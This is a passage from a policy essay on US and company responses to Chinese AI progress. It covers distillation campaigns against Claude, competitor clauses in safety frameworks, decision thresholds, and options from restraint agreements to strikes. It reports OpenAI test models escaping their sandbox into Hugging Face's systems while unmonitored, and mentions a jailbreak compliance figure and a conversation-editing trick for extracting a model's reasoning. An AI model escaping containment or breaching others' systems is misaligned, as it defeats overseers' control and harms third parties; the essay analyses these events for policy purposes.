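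The essay also had a diplomatic purpose. It blamed unilateral export controls for damaging trust and promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China founded in Shanghai in 2026. China had already included concern about loss of control in a safety framework in 2024 and developed it further in 2025, as ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) explains. In January 2026 People's Daily (2026), the Communist Party's newspaper, printed a conversation in which the AI researcher Zeng Yi argued for going slightly slower to make superintelligent AI safe.

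A government can therefore respond to a rival's stronger models by regulating its own. Disclosure rules could help Chinese companies repair flaws before an American model or its user exploits them. ifeng also reports that Xi and Trump agreed in September to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents, which could help both countries in an emergency. Neither measure would give China a better model, and strict safety standards might delay the next one. If the Chinese government accepts that delay, a widening gap in capability will not by itself show that it failed to react.

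## How AI companies respond before governments do

Baidu presented its answer to ChatGPT almost four months before the Chinese government finished its rules for chatbots. American AI companies usually move before their government too. They can try a rival's product on the day it comes out, and they soon see whether customers are leaving. A chief executive can also move existing computers and staff to a new project without asking a legislature for money.

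### Replies to ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini 3

| Rival's release | Company's reaction | Days later |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Press reports a "code red" at Google | 21 |
| | Google announces its chatbot, Bard | 68 |
| | Google opens Bard to the public | 111 |
| | Google announces Gemini | 371 |
| DeepSeek R1, 20 January 2025 | OpenAI promises free users its o3-mini model | 3 |
| | OpenAI releases o3-mini | 11 |
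| | Meta releases Llama 4 | 75 |
| Gemini 3, 18 November 2025 | OpenAI's chief executive declares a "code red" | 13 |
| | OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 | 23 |

Google already had a conversational model, LaMDA, when ChatGPT appeared, but had not released it widely. It built Bard on a smaller version of LaMDA. Bard made a factual error in Google's promotional material, and the parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google released Gemini, a family of models designed to compete with OpenAI's best, a year after ChatGPT appeared.

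OpenAI was already working on both models before its rivals' releases, so it responded less quickly than the dates suggest. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in December 2024 that o3-mini would come out around the end of January, so DeepSeek probably affected the price more than the date. After Gemini 3 came out, Altman told staff to concentrate on ChatGPT and put off work on advertising and shopping agents. GPT-5.2 followed ten days later, but OpenAI had been developing it for months.

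Meta reportedly set up four "war rooms" within a week of R1's release to study how DeepSeek had built the model. Llama 4 still disappointed many developers, and in June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive to help lead a new laboratory.

A large AI company can change its priorities within about two weeks and, within a month, release a product that was already nearly finished. But catching up with a rival can take a year or more, as it did for Google.

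### Companies that catch their rivals copying

AI companies sometimes learn about a rival's progress before any government tester can. When a developer trains its own model on an American model's answers, a method called distillation, the American company can look for signs of this in its own traffic.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

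| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe replies |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of tools, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools |

That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which could look like ordinary heavy use. Anthropic found the campaigns by looking across accounts for repeated prompts, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It matched some of the request data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, a faster reaction than any in the first table.

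CAISI can't get this evidence by testing a finished model, but outsiders can't easily check it. The post gives no dates for the campaigns, so readers can't calculate how long Anthropic took to notice them or to tell the government.

It is harder to judge how much the copying helped. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the reported exchanges, so copying Claude is unlikely to explain most of its progress. But a small set of well-chosen answers can be valuable late in training, and DeepSeek may also have used other companies' models. That same month, OpenAI wrote to the House China committee describing evidence of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models" (quoted in Defense One, 2026).

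The accusation also has critics. Fortune (2026) compared it with standard industry practice, and Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a widely accepted technique that American laboratories now call theft. Anthropic agrees that distillation is often legitimate, since companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. It objects to the use of false accounts and the violation of its terms of service. Those are good grounds for closing an account, but they don't settle whether copying a model's answers is, or should be, illegal.

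Anthropic responded by building automated detectors, tightening checks on the kinds of account that distillers often abused, and sharing technical clues with other laboratories, cloud companies and authorities. These measures did not stop distillation. Services that resell access replace each banned account with another, and one such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), in October 2026 Anthropic reported more industrial-scale attempts and stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which had been a way to extract the model's reasoning.

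### When the government followed

The White House published a memo on distillation on 23 April 2026, 59 days after Anthropic's post. Bloomberg's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) called it the first major US response to the companies' complaints. Officials had known of the suspicion for much longer, because OpenAI and Microsoft were already investigating DeepSeek in January 2025, about 15 months before the memo.

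In the memo, the government promised to share intelligence with developers, help them strengthen their defences and explore ways to hold foreign companies accountable. But the memo was not binding and, as The Next Web noted, included no sanctions. A day earlier, a House committee had approved a bill that would list the companies responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

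In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). By mid-October the government had added no Chinese model developer to the Entity List over distillation, and in mid-November Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the bill. Almost nine months after Anthropic's public report, it was still mostly the companies that were blocking distillers.

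Diplomacy may explain part of the delay. In April, an expert quoted by O'Brien of the Associated Press thought Trump might not want to upset Xi Jinping before a planned visit to Beijing in May.

### What a company can't do

Anthropic's refusal to sell Claude in China works like a private export control on one product. The company can close a Chinese laboratory's accounts, but it can't freeze the laboratory's assets or stop another company from renting chips to it.

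The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on renting advanced chips abroad showed that the government has more power than AI companies to slow a rival. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, welcomed the rule in Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Ten days later, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot expected its usual six months between major releases to stretch to 12 or more if it lost overseas computing entirely. The rule may not achieve a complete cutoff, but no American AI company could threaten anything similar by itself.

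Companies can help defend the public, though they choose whom to help. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as they averaged per month in 2025. That protects everyone who uses Firefox. A small water company that is not a partner still depends on its suppliers or on the government.

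A company also cannot bargain with Beijing over chips, trade and military risks together. Its managers may care about national security, as Anthropic's decision to give up Chinese customers suggests, but they also answer to investors. A government may weigh these interests badly, as the quarrel over Megaspeed showed, but voters can at least replace it.

The government can also slow a company's response. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for 19 days. OpenAI limited its first preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). It opened the model to the public on 9 July.

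### The interest in describing a rival as close

A company that reports a rival's gains often wants something from the government, as the employers of Mulliner and Dawson did in 1909. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that America's lead over China was narrowing, and in the same submission asked for the right to train on copyrighted material. That November Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the Financial Times that China was "going to win the AI race". Huang wanted permission to sell chips to China, while Anthropic wanted tighter controls on chip sales. Companies that want opposite policies can therefore both gain from describing China as close.

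Anthropic made its case in *2028*, published on 14 May 2026, which describes two possible futures. In one, the United States tightens its controls and is 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. In the other, it doesn't, and Chinese models are only a few months behind or close to level.

The paper cites an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. It argues that Chinese laboratories have talented staff and stay close mainly by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models, so closing those routes would widen the American lead. The paper expects the lead to then grow further because finding better methods takes many experiments, which also need chips, and because AI increasingly helps to build its successors.

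Anthropic wants America to have a long lead partly because it fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use the best models for repression, hacking and war. It also thinks a close race would push companies in both countries to release models before testing them properly, and make governments reluctant to regulate. It cites a CAISI test as evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Under a common jailbreak, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts but expects them to go better if America is well ahead.

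The paper doesn't exaggerate China's position at the time. It put American models "at least several months ahead", and two weeks earlier CAISI had estimated a lead of eight months. The forecast of 12 to 24 months is weaker, because the paper doesn't show how Anthropic arrived at it. Also, if Chinese gains come more from efficient training than from smuggling and copying, closing the loopholes will widen the lead less than Anthropic expects. The paper's reply, that efficiency also depends on computing power, is reasonable but doesn't establish how large the effect would be.

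The recommendations would also help Anthropic's business. They include making distillation attacks clearly illegal, which would protect its product, and promoting exports of American AI, which would help sell it. Blaming China's progress on copying also helps the company by making a cheaper competitor look less original. In July, Anthropic again urged tighter controls and warned that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap by distillation, according to Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*.

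A company's stake in a policy doesn't make its analysis wrong, and a government that ignored such companies would lose some of its best information. To check a company's claims, the government can ask for the account records behind a distillation report and have CAISI test the rival's model. It should trust the company's forecasts less, especially when they support a policy the company would profit from.

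### Safety rules that depend on rivals

The largest AI companies have written policies on which safeguards a dangerous model needs. Some of these policies now account for rivals that don't take the same precautions.

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework and wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). The requirements depend on a model's level of capability. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing a model with "High" capability, which could make existing routes to severe harm worse. A model with "Critical" capability could open entirely new routes to severe harm, so it also needs safeguards during development.

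OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets conditions for relaxing its safeguards in response to a rival. OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce it publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support its claim that they are.

The reasoning is based on marginal risk, the danger that one more model adds. If criminals can already get the same help from a careless company's model, OpenAI's refusal protects few people and may lose it customers. But criminals don't always have an equally good alternative, and OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions hold. The last condition also compares OpenAI only with the careless rival, so if several companies adopted the same clause, they could all weaken their safeguards until they were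 just above those of the least careful company without breaking their rules.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it replaced a policy that generally committed it to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its rivals did, and to pause if it couldn't. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what rivals do from stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. One executive, quoted by Semafor, explained the change by saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

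Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still contains promises to delay. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Anthropic's position | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clearly ahead of every competitor | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained |
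| Every competitor at this level has strong safety measures | Delay until its own measures are at least as good overall |
| A competitor is close and lacks strong safety measures | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

The last row matters most for a race with China. If a careless Chinese laboratory were only a few months behind, neither promise to delay would clearly apply. An American company's estimate of the capability lag would then affect how cautious it had to be, and it would make that estimate while under pressure to release its model.

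Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The argument is serious, but every company can believe it is the careful one. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

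Competition had already put pressure on safety checks. In January 2023 The New York Times reported that Google planned a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of possible harm from AI products. In April 2025 The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI's safety reviews had become much shorter since GPT-4.

Companies sometimes choose to slow down. In July 2026 OpenAI models under test broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI announced it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its coming model Astra, and slowed development as its framework required. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training and a longer hold on its largest planned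 run of reinforcement learning. New monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered.

OpenAI promised to revise its safety framework while Chinese rivals were releasing strong models every few weeks, so a competitor clause doesn't make a company abandon caution. But Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company acted after a break-in and had not been monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI was still using the existing framework when it rated Astra Critical on 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra*.

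### Does private speed close the gap or hide it?

If the threat is that China will have better commercial models, American companies can deal with much of it themselves. They have kept a lead of several months through every Chinese release so far. A government that saw this and did nothing more might be acting sensibly.

A lead protects less against other threats. GLM-5.3 can help an attacker break into a hospital's network whether or not an American company has something better. If American and Chinese models improve at the same pace, the lag in months stays the same while the Chinese models become more dangerous. Officials who watch only the lag may think the companies have solved the problem. In Jones and Baumgartner's terms, the companies' success weakens the signal that something needs to change, so policy stays the same for longer.

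When Anthropic wrote its first safety policy in 2023, it hoped that evidence of dangerous capabilities would persuade governments to act by the time safeguards became too difficult for one company to implement alone. In May 2025 it introduced stronger protections against chemical and biological weapons, on its own and at reasonable cost. In February 2026 it concluded that government action on AI safety had "moved slowly" (Anthropic, 2026). It blamed an anti-regulatory political climate and the ambiguity of its own evidence. One laboratory trial of biological risk took so long that more powerful models were available by the time it finished.

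Nobody can show that the government would have acted sooner if Anthropic had done less. But the next safeguards may be more than any company can build alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that found that protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. If officials start preparing that help only when a company asks for it, they will have gained no time from the company's early action.

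## When acting early pays, and how a reply can be prepared

A government that acts before it is sure of a threat will sometimes spend money on a danger that doesn't exist or that it has overestimated, as the British Admiralty did in 1909. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how likely the warning is to be true, how much harm the threat would do and how much of that harm a reply would prevent.

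### A threshold for acting

A simple rule is to act if

p × L × e > C

where p is the chance that the warning is true, L is the loss if it is true and the government does nothing, e is the share of that loss that a reply would prevent, and C is the cost of the reply.

Suppose, with invented figures, that L = 100, C = 5 and e = 0.5. The reply prevents 50 units of loss if the threat is real, so it is worth making if p is above 5/50, or 0.10. A government should then act even on some warnings that it thinks are probably false. If it waits until a reply can prevent only a fifth of the loss, e falls to 0.2 and the threshold rises to 5/20, or 0.25. A warning with a 15% chance of being true would justify acting today but not later, unless the evidence had become stronger.

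This rule compares acting with doing nothing, but a government can also wait and try to find out more. Suppose that by the end of the delay its testers or spies will know for certain whether the threat is real. Suppose also that it can spend 1 unit now on preparations that keep e at 0.5 until then. The table gives the expected benefit of each choice, after costs.

| Choice | Formula | p = 0.05 | p = 0.10 | p = 0.20 | p = 0.90 |
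|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act in full now | 50p − 5 | −2.5 | 0 | 5 | 40 |
| Wait unprepared, act if the threat is real | 15p | 0.75 | 1.5 | 3 | 13.5 |
| Prepare now, act if the threat is real | 45p − 1 | 1.25 | 3.5 | 8 | 39.5 |

Acting at once is better than waiting unprepared only if p is above about 14%. Preparing is the best of the three choices for any p between about 3% and 80%. In practice the range would be narrower, because evidence seldom settles a question completely and preparations seldom keep a reply fully effective. But in this example most of the benefit comes from having a good reply available when the answer arrives.

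The formula leaves out some of the harm a reply can do. A reply may provoke the rival into racing harder. If that does another 5 units of harm, C doubles, and so does the threshold for acting now, from 10% to 20%. A government in a hurry may also press companies to cut safety work, which does harm even if the warning was right. If the warning was wrong, officials may ignore the next one. Counting that as another 5 units of harm, incurred only after a false alarm, raises the threshold to about 27%.

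The size of L is just as uncertain, and halving it doubles the threshold. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* doubts that AGI could leave an enemy defenceless through cyberattacks, partly because even an AGI would have no reliable way into computers physically cut off from other networks. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds that even a superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence.

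How quickly e falls depends on the reply. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, the former US Navy secretary calls the first mover's advantage in AI hacking "significant but perishable". The first country to get a model with strong hacking abilities can use it to repair its own software, but only until others have something similar. Waiting a few months could waste most of that opportunity.

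Nobody can measure these four quantities precisely, but the formula can still help people find the source of a disagreement. For example, two ministers who disagree about whether a Chinese model is "urgent" may agree on p and differ only about L.

### The missile gap

Between 1957 and 1961 many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was about to overtake them in long-range missiles. It tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October. In November the Gaither committee, which President Eisenhower had appointed, recommended about $44 billion of extra spending over five years, roughly a year's defence spending at the time. About half was for fallout shelters. In August 1958 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged these fears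 by boasting that his factories made missiles like sausages.

In September 1961 a new estimate lowered the number of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number was four. American spy planes had found little sign of a large deployment, but they had photographed only part of the country. Satellites largely settled the question. They returned their first film in August 1960, about three years after the alarm began.

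A surprise attack that destroyed America's bombers on the ground would have been a catastrophe, so even a small chance of one justified some reply. But the formula applies to each measure separately. Keeping some bombers ready to take off within minutes was fairly cheap and would have saved many of them. Eisenhower also sped up work on the Polaris missile submarines, which were hard to find and so worth having whether the Soviet Union had four missiles or 500. He declined to build the shelters, which would have cost more than $20 billion.

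John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a missile gap with the Soviet Union. In February 1961 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap, but in March Kennedy still asked Congress for more missiles and submarines. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1962 Khrushchev secretly sent missiles to Cuba, and historians generally count the American lead among his motives. He also wanted to protect Cuba, and the United States would have built many missiles without the scare, so the mistaken estimate doesn't fully explain the crisis.

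The missile gap is weaker evidence that false alarms make officials ignore later warnings. Washington believed in the gap even though American intelligence had overestimated the number of Soviet bombers only a few years before.

### Why governments overreact

Scholars who study surprise have focused on governments that did too little, but nobody knows whether underreaction or overreaction is more common. Research on foreign-policy failures has compared three cases of each. The overreactions were the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the response to swine flu in 2009, and the closing of northern European airspace after a volcano erupted in Iceland in April 2010. The underreactions were to al-Qaeda before September 2001, to the financial risks that led to the crash of 2008, and to Russia's intentions in Ukraine before 2014.

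Both kinds of mistake had similar causes, including a vivid lesson from a recent crisis that did not fit the new one. Bird flu had taught health experts to expect a deadly virus. They judged the spread of swine flu correctly but recognised too late that it was no more lethal than ordinary flu. American central bankers made the opposite mistake. After coping well when the dotcom bubble burst in 2001, they paid too little attention to the bubble growing in mortgages.

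Another cause was leaving a problem to specialists in one kind of risk. Aviation regulators followed a rule that aircraft should avoid volcanic ash at any concentration, and daily flights fell by more than 80% within three days. The airspace closure cost the industry over $1.7 billion. Decision-makers' existing preferences mattered too. Before the invasion of Iraq, leaders assumed the worst about the danger of doing nothing and the best about the war's aftermath.

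Six cases, chosen partly because the press had treated them as fiascos, can't show how often these causes matter. But they suggest that letting the Pentagon alone decide how to respond to Chinese AI would be risky, because defence officials would probably see the danger of falling behind more clearly than the danger of releasing an unsafe American model. They also suggest that more warnings, and officials more willing to believe them, could make matters worse, because a government that gets more warnings than it can deal with may first overreact and then stop responding.

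### Small steps and agreed triggers

The aviation regulators found a better reply within five days. They changed how they measured the ash and reopened the airspace in stages, dividing it into three zones by ash concentration. A government facing an uncertain report about a rival's AI could likewise begin with steps that are easy to reverse, such as more testing and faster software repairs, and add more burdensome ones as the evidence improves.

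Such steps have support in Washington. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports on a meeting of about 80 officials, researchers and company staff at the US Capitol in September 2025. Speakers disagreed widely about when AGI might arrive but mostly agreed on "no-regrets" actions, much as RAND's players had.

But some replies don't work at all below a certain size. A control on one company's chips, for example, may only send buyers to another supplier. Tightening controls gradually also prompts the rival to stockpile. A step that is easy to reverse is easy to bargain away, as the restriction on Nvidia's H20 chip was.

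Governments can also decide beforehand what evidence will trigger the next step. *Warning Without Response*, an essay by Monnier, Benett and colleagues about preventing armed conflict, attributes some of the delay between warning and action to unclear triggers. It proposes clear thresholds and a procedure that the agencies involved have agreed on in advance. For AI, the Federation of American Scientists suggests watching for strategically important abilities, such as automating much of AI research or working alone for long periods, rather than scores on academic tests.

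A trigger needs a measure, a threshold and a required action. For example, the National Security Council might have to meet within two weeks if CAISI found that China's lag in hacking had fallen below three months. AI companies already have rules somewhat like this, and OpenAI followed its own when it slowed work on Astra. But Anthropic replaced its policy when competition from rivals made a pause look too damaging, and a government could replace its trigger for the same reason.

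A rival's lag is also hard to measure. A trigger set at a lag of six months would have gone off for DeepSeek V4 Pro on the company's own figures but not on CAISI's. A rival that knew the threshold could also keep its best model private, or release one just below it, as Nvidia did with chips. A trigger that forces officials to decide by a certain date is therefore safer than one that starts a reply automatically, and it would still stop them from putting off the question indefinitely.

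### Money and rules kept ready

In the worked example, with a warning in January 2027, a reserve that Congress had already funded could cut the wait for money from 21 months or more to weeks. The Pentagon's existing emergency routes mostly take money from other programmes or need a new vote. China's chip funds give some support for a standing reserve, since China used its existing fund to respond to the American controls more than a year before the new one was ready.

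Monnier and colleagues recommend flexible funding over several years, possibly through trust funds for prevention. They cite an International Monetary Fund paper that found a return of $26 to $75 for each dollar spent on prevention in countries that had not had a conflict, and up to $103 in countries that had. Those figures compare the cost of prevention with the damage done by wars. A rival's better model may do no comparable damage, so the figures give little idea of what a reserve for AI would return.

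Congress would have good reason to distrust such a fund, because officials could use it for projects that members had rejected. Members could limit the fund's size, require notice before each payment and make unused money expire. Even then, the fund would be useful mainly for things that already exist, such as computing time, more testers or a weapon in production.

Drafting rules in advance can save time without much spending, as Norway's existing law did in the Bergen Engines case. But a finished text would have removed only one obstacle to the American rule on rented chips, because officials also disagreed about whether they wanted it.

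Drafts also go out of date. The American chip limits of October 2022 did not cover Nvidia's A800, which appeared a month later. Officials could settle the slower parts first, such as the legal authority, the definitions and the countries covered, and set the technical limits only when they need the rule. They would have to keep the draft confidential, or buyers would stock up before it took effect.

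### Plans, rehearsals and someone who must answer

In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025), Chorev and Predd point out that American leaders could foresee many of the forces behind the attacks of September 2001, the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly had no plans for the hardest forms those events might take. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* draws the same lesson for AI, describing it as a common finding of RAND's research that governments must develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it happens.

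Smith and colleagues give a more specific reason. They think the effects of AGI are too uncertain for the government to make policy for most of them in advance, so it will probably make much of its policy in response to incidents. It can still prepare for those incidents. In their Robot Insurgency exercises, players wanted a plan for finding compromised systems, including robots, and shutting them down. They did not think the United States had done the necessary thinking or could carry out such a plan. In one exercise, players also realised that an AI loose on the world's networks might have compromised the telephones and email they would need to coordinate a reply.

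A plan of this kind should include practical details, such as which companies to call, who can order a shutdown and how to reach them if the usual network fails. Officials could settle these without predicting when AGI will arrive. Europe is even less prepared. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, call for a preparedness plan that would start with an official report, ideally finished within six months.

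Rehearsals can show whether a plan works. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* reports hundreds of simulations so far. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise in July 2026 in which members of two House committees played the American government. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese government. In Canada, the office that supports the prime minister and cabinet helped run a full-day exercise in spring 2025, according to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*.

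There is little evidence yet that such exercises make a real reply faster. A rehearsal can also teach the wrong lesson, as British planning for influenza did before COVID-19. It would help to vary the scenario and to include the people who control budgets and draft regulations, since the games usually let players skip the budgeting and drafting.

A plan also needs somebody to start it. The Federation of American Scientists suggests a coordination centre for advanced AI, modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, which brings together intelligence and planning from many agencies. Such a centre might stop a report from being overlooked as it passes between departments, but it would not oblige anyone to respond.

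A stronger rule would give one named official 30 days to answer each formal warning in writing. The answer would describe the government's response, or explain why it was doing nothing and when it would reconsider. Later inquiries could then tell whether the government had considered the warning and decided not to act, or had neglected it. The history of mine-resistant trucks in Iraq indirectly supports this rule, because the Marines' request for them made little progress until the defence secretary made it his priority.

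One objection is that an official who expects blame for every missed threat will overreact, or will answer each warning with a promise to "monitor the situation". Limiting formal warnings to a few a year would help, and so would requiring the official to estimate the downsides of both acting and waiting.

### Riding out a rival's lead

A government could also try to reduce its need for a fast reply. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper published in April, that an all-out race is dangerous because each side expects the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's new AI-enabled weapons, without aiming to win the race or slow it down.

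They draw on the Cold War, when both superpowers built nuclear forces that could survive a first strike. A president with missiles safe in submarines did not have to launch them at the first report of an attack, which might be a false alarm caused by a flock of birds or a computer fault. Backup systems for electricity, banking and communications could likewise give leaders time to check a report about AI.

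Resilience reduces L in the formula. If it cuts the loss in the earlier example from 100 to 40, the threshold for acting rises from 10% to 25%, so the government can reasonably wait for better evidence. Resilience also protects against threats that nobody has warned of, and a rival is less likely to see a backup power system as a step towards attack.

Resilience is slow to build, though. Much of it would have to go through the same budgets and rule-making as any other reply, so a government has to start before the warning arrives. It also protects better against a sudden attack than against a gradual loss of economic or military strength. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, tries to address the gradual loss by arguing that a country that manages AI's risks well may overtake one that rushes ahead. That is plausible if the leader suffers a serious accident, but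 less so if AI soon starts to improve itself and the lead keeps growing.

### Restraint by agreement

Washington and Beijing could also agree to limit what each does. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience as an alternative to great powers threatening to attack each other's AI projects.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) explains why such an agreement is hard to keep. It models the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by breaking an agreement whatever the other does, though both would do better if both kept it than if both broke it. In a single round, cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

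Real governments deal with each other repeatedly, which can make restraint worthwhile. Suppose, with invented figures, that each side gets 3 units of benefit a month if both show restraint and 1 if both cheat, and that a lone cheater gets 4. Suppose also that once one side discovers cheating, both cheat from then on. If discovery takes a month, restraint is worthwhile as long as each side values each month at least a third as much as the one before. If discovery takes six months, that figure rises to about 83%. An agreement is therefore much more fragile if cheating can stay hidden or the other side is slow to react. Government testers can't help much with detecting cheating, because they see only released models.

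In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (June 2026), Ferguson saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement. Trump and Xi had discussed AI in Beijing that May, and in September they agreed on talks and an incident channel, but these fall far short of limits on training. Even so, all four groups in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises thought cooperation with China would be vital against an escaped AI, and they wanted a private channel to Beijing in place before the crisis. Such a channel would cost little and could be useful even if the two governments never agreed on anything else.

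### Planning to use force

The most controversial proposal is to prepare to use coercion to stop China from developing AGI. *Superpowers and AGI*, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) on 27 August 2026, assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is imminent or already exists. Its author, Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene, and preparations to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. He also recommends diplomatic channels with China and a better way to track progress towards AGI.

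Press coverage focused on the military options. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes passages on sabotaging a rival's AGI by infiltration or cyberattack, and on bombing data centres with conventional weapons. Stokes suggests cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. But according to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, he also calls one option, apparently the strikes, the most dangerous and the most likely to lead to war. The recommendation is to study intervention, not to advise the president to order it.

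William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, objected that strikes would risk a war between two nuclear powers, and that it would be reckless to attack data centres over what China might do with them later. The formula strengthens this objection. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a successful strike would prevent 50 units of loss but carries a 10% chance of a war that would cause 1,000. The expected loss from war alone is 100 units, twice what the strike would prevent, so the strike would be a mistake even if the warning were certainly true.

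The report also argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a country would still have to turn it into wealth and military power at a reasonable cost. It warns, too, that AGI might not arrive at a single, observable moment. A strike meant to prevent AGI would have to come early, when the evidence was weakest and the benefit least certain.

There is still a case for studying strikes in advance. A frightened president might otherwise improvise an attack in a few days, and officials who had worked through the likely Chinese response would be better able to argue against it. But detailed target lists could make an attack look like a ready solution, and if Beijing learned of them, it might hide or disperse its data centres, which would make its progress harder to measure. If the government studies strikes, it should keep the launch decision slow, with no automatic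 trigger and no authority delegated in advance.
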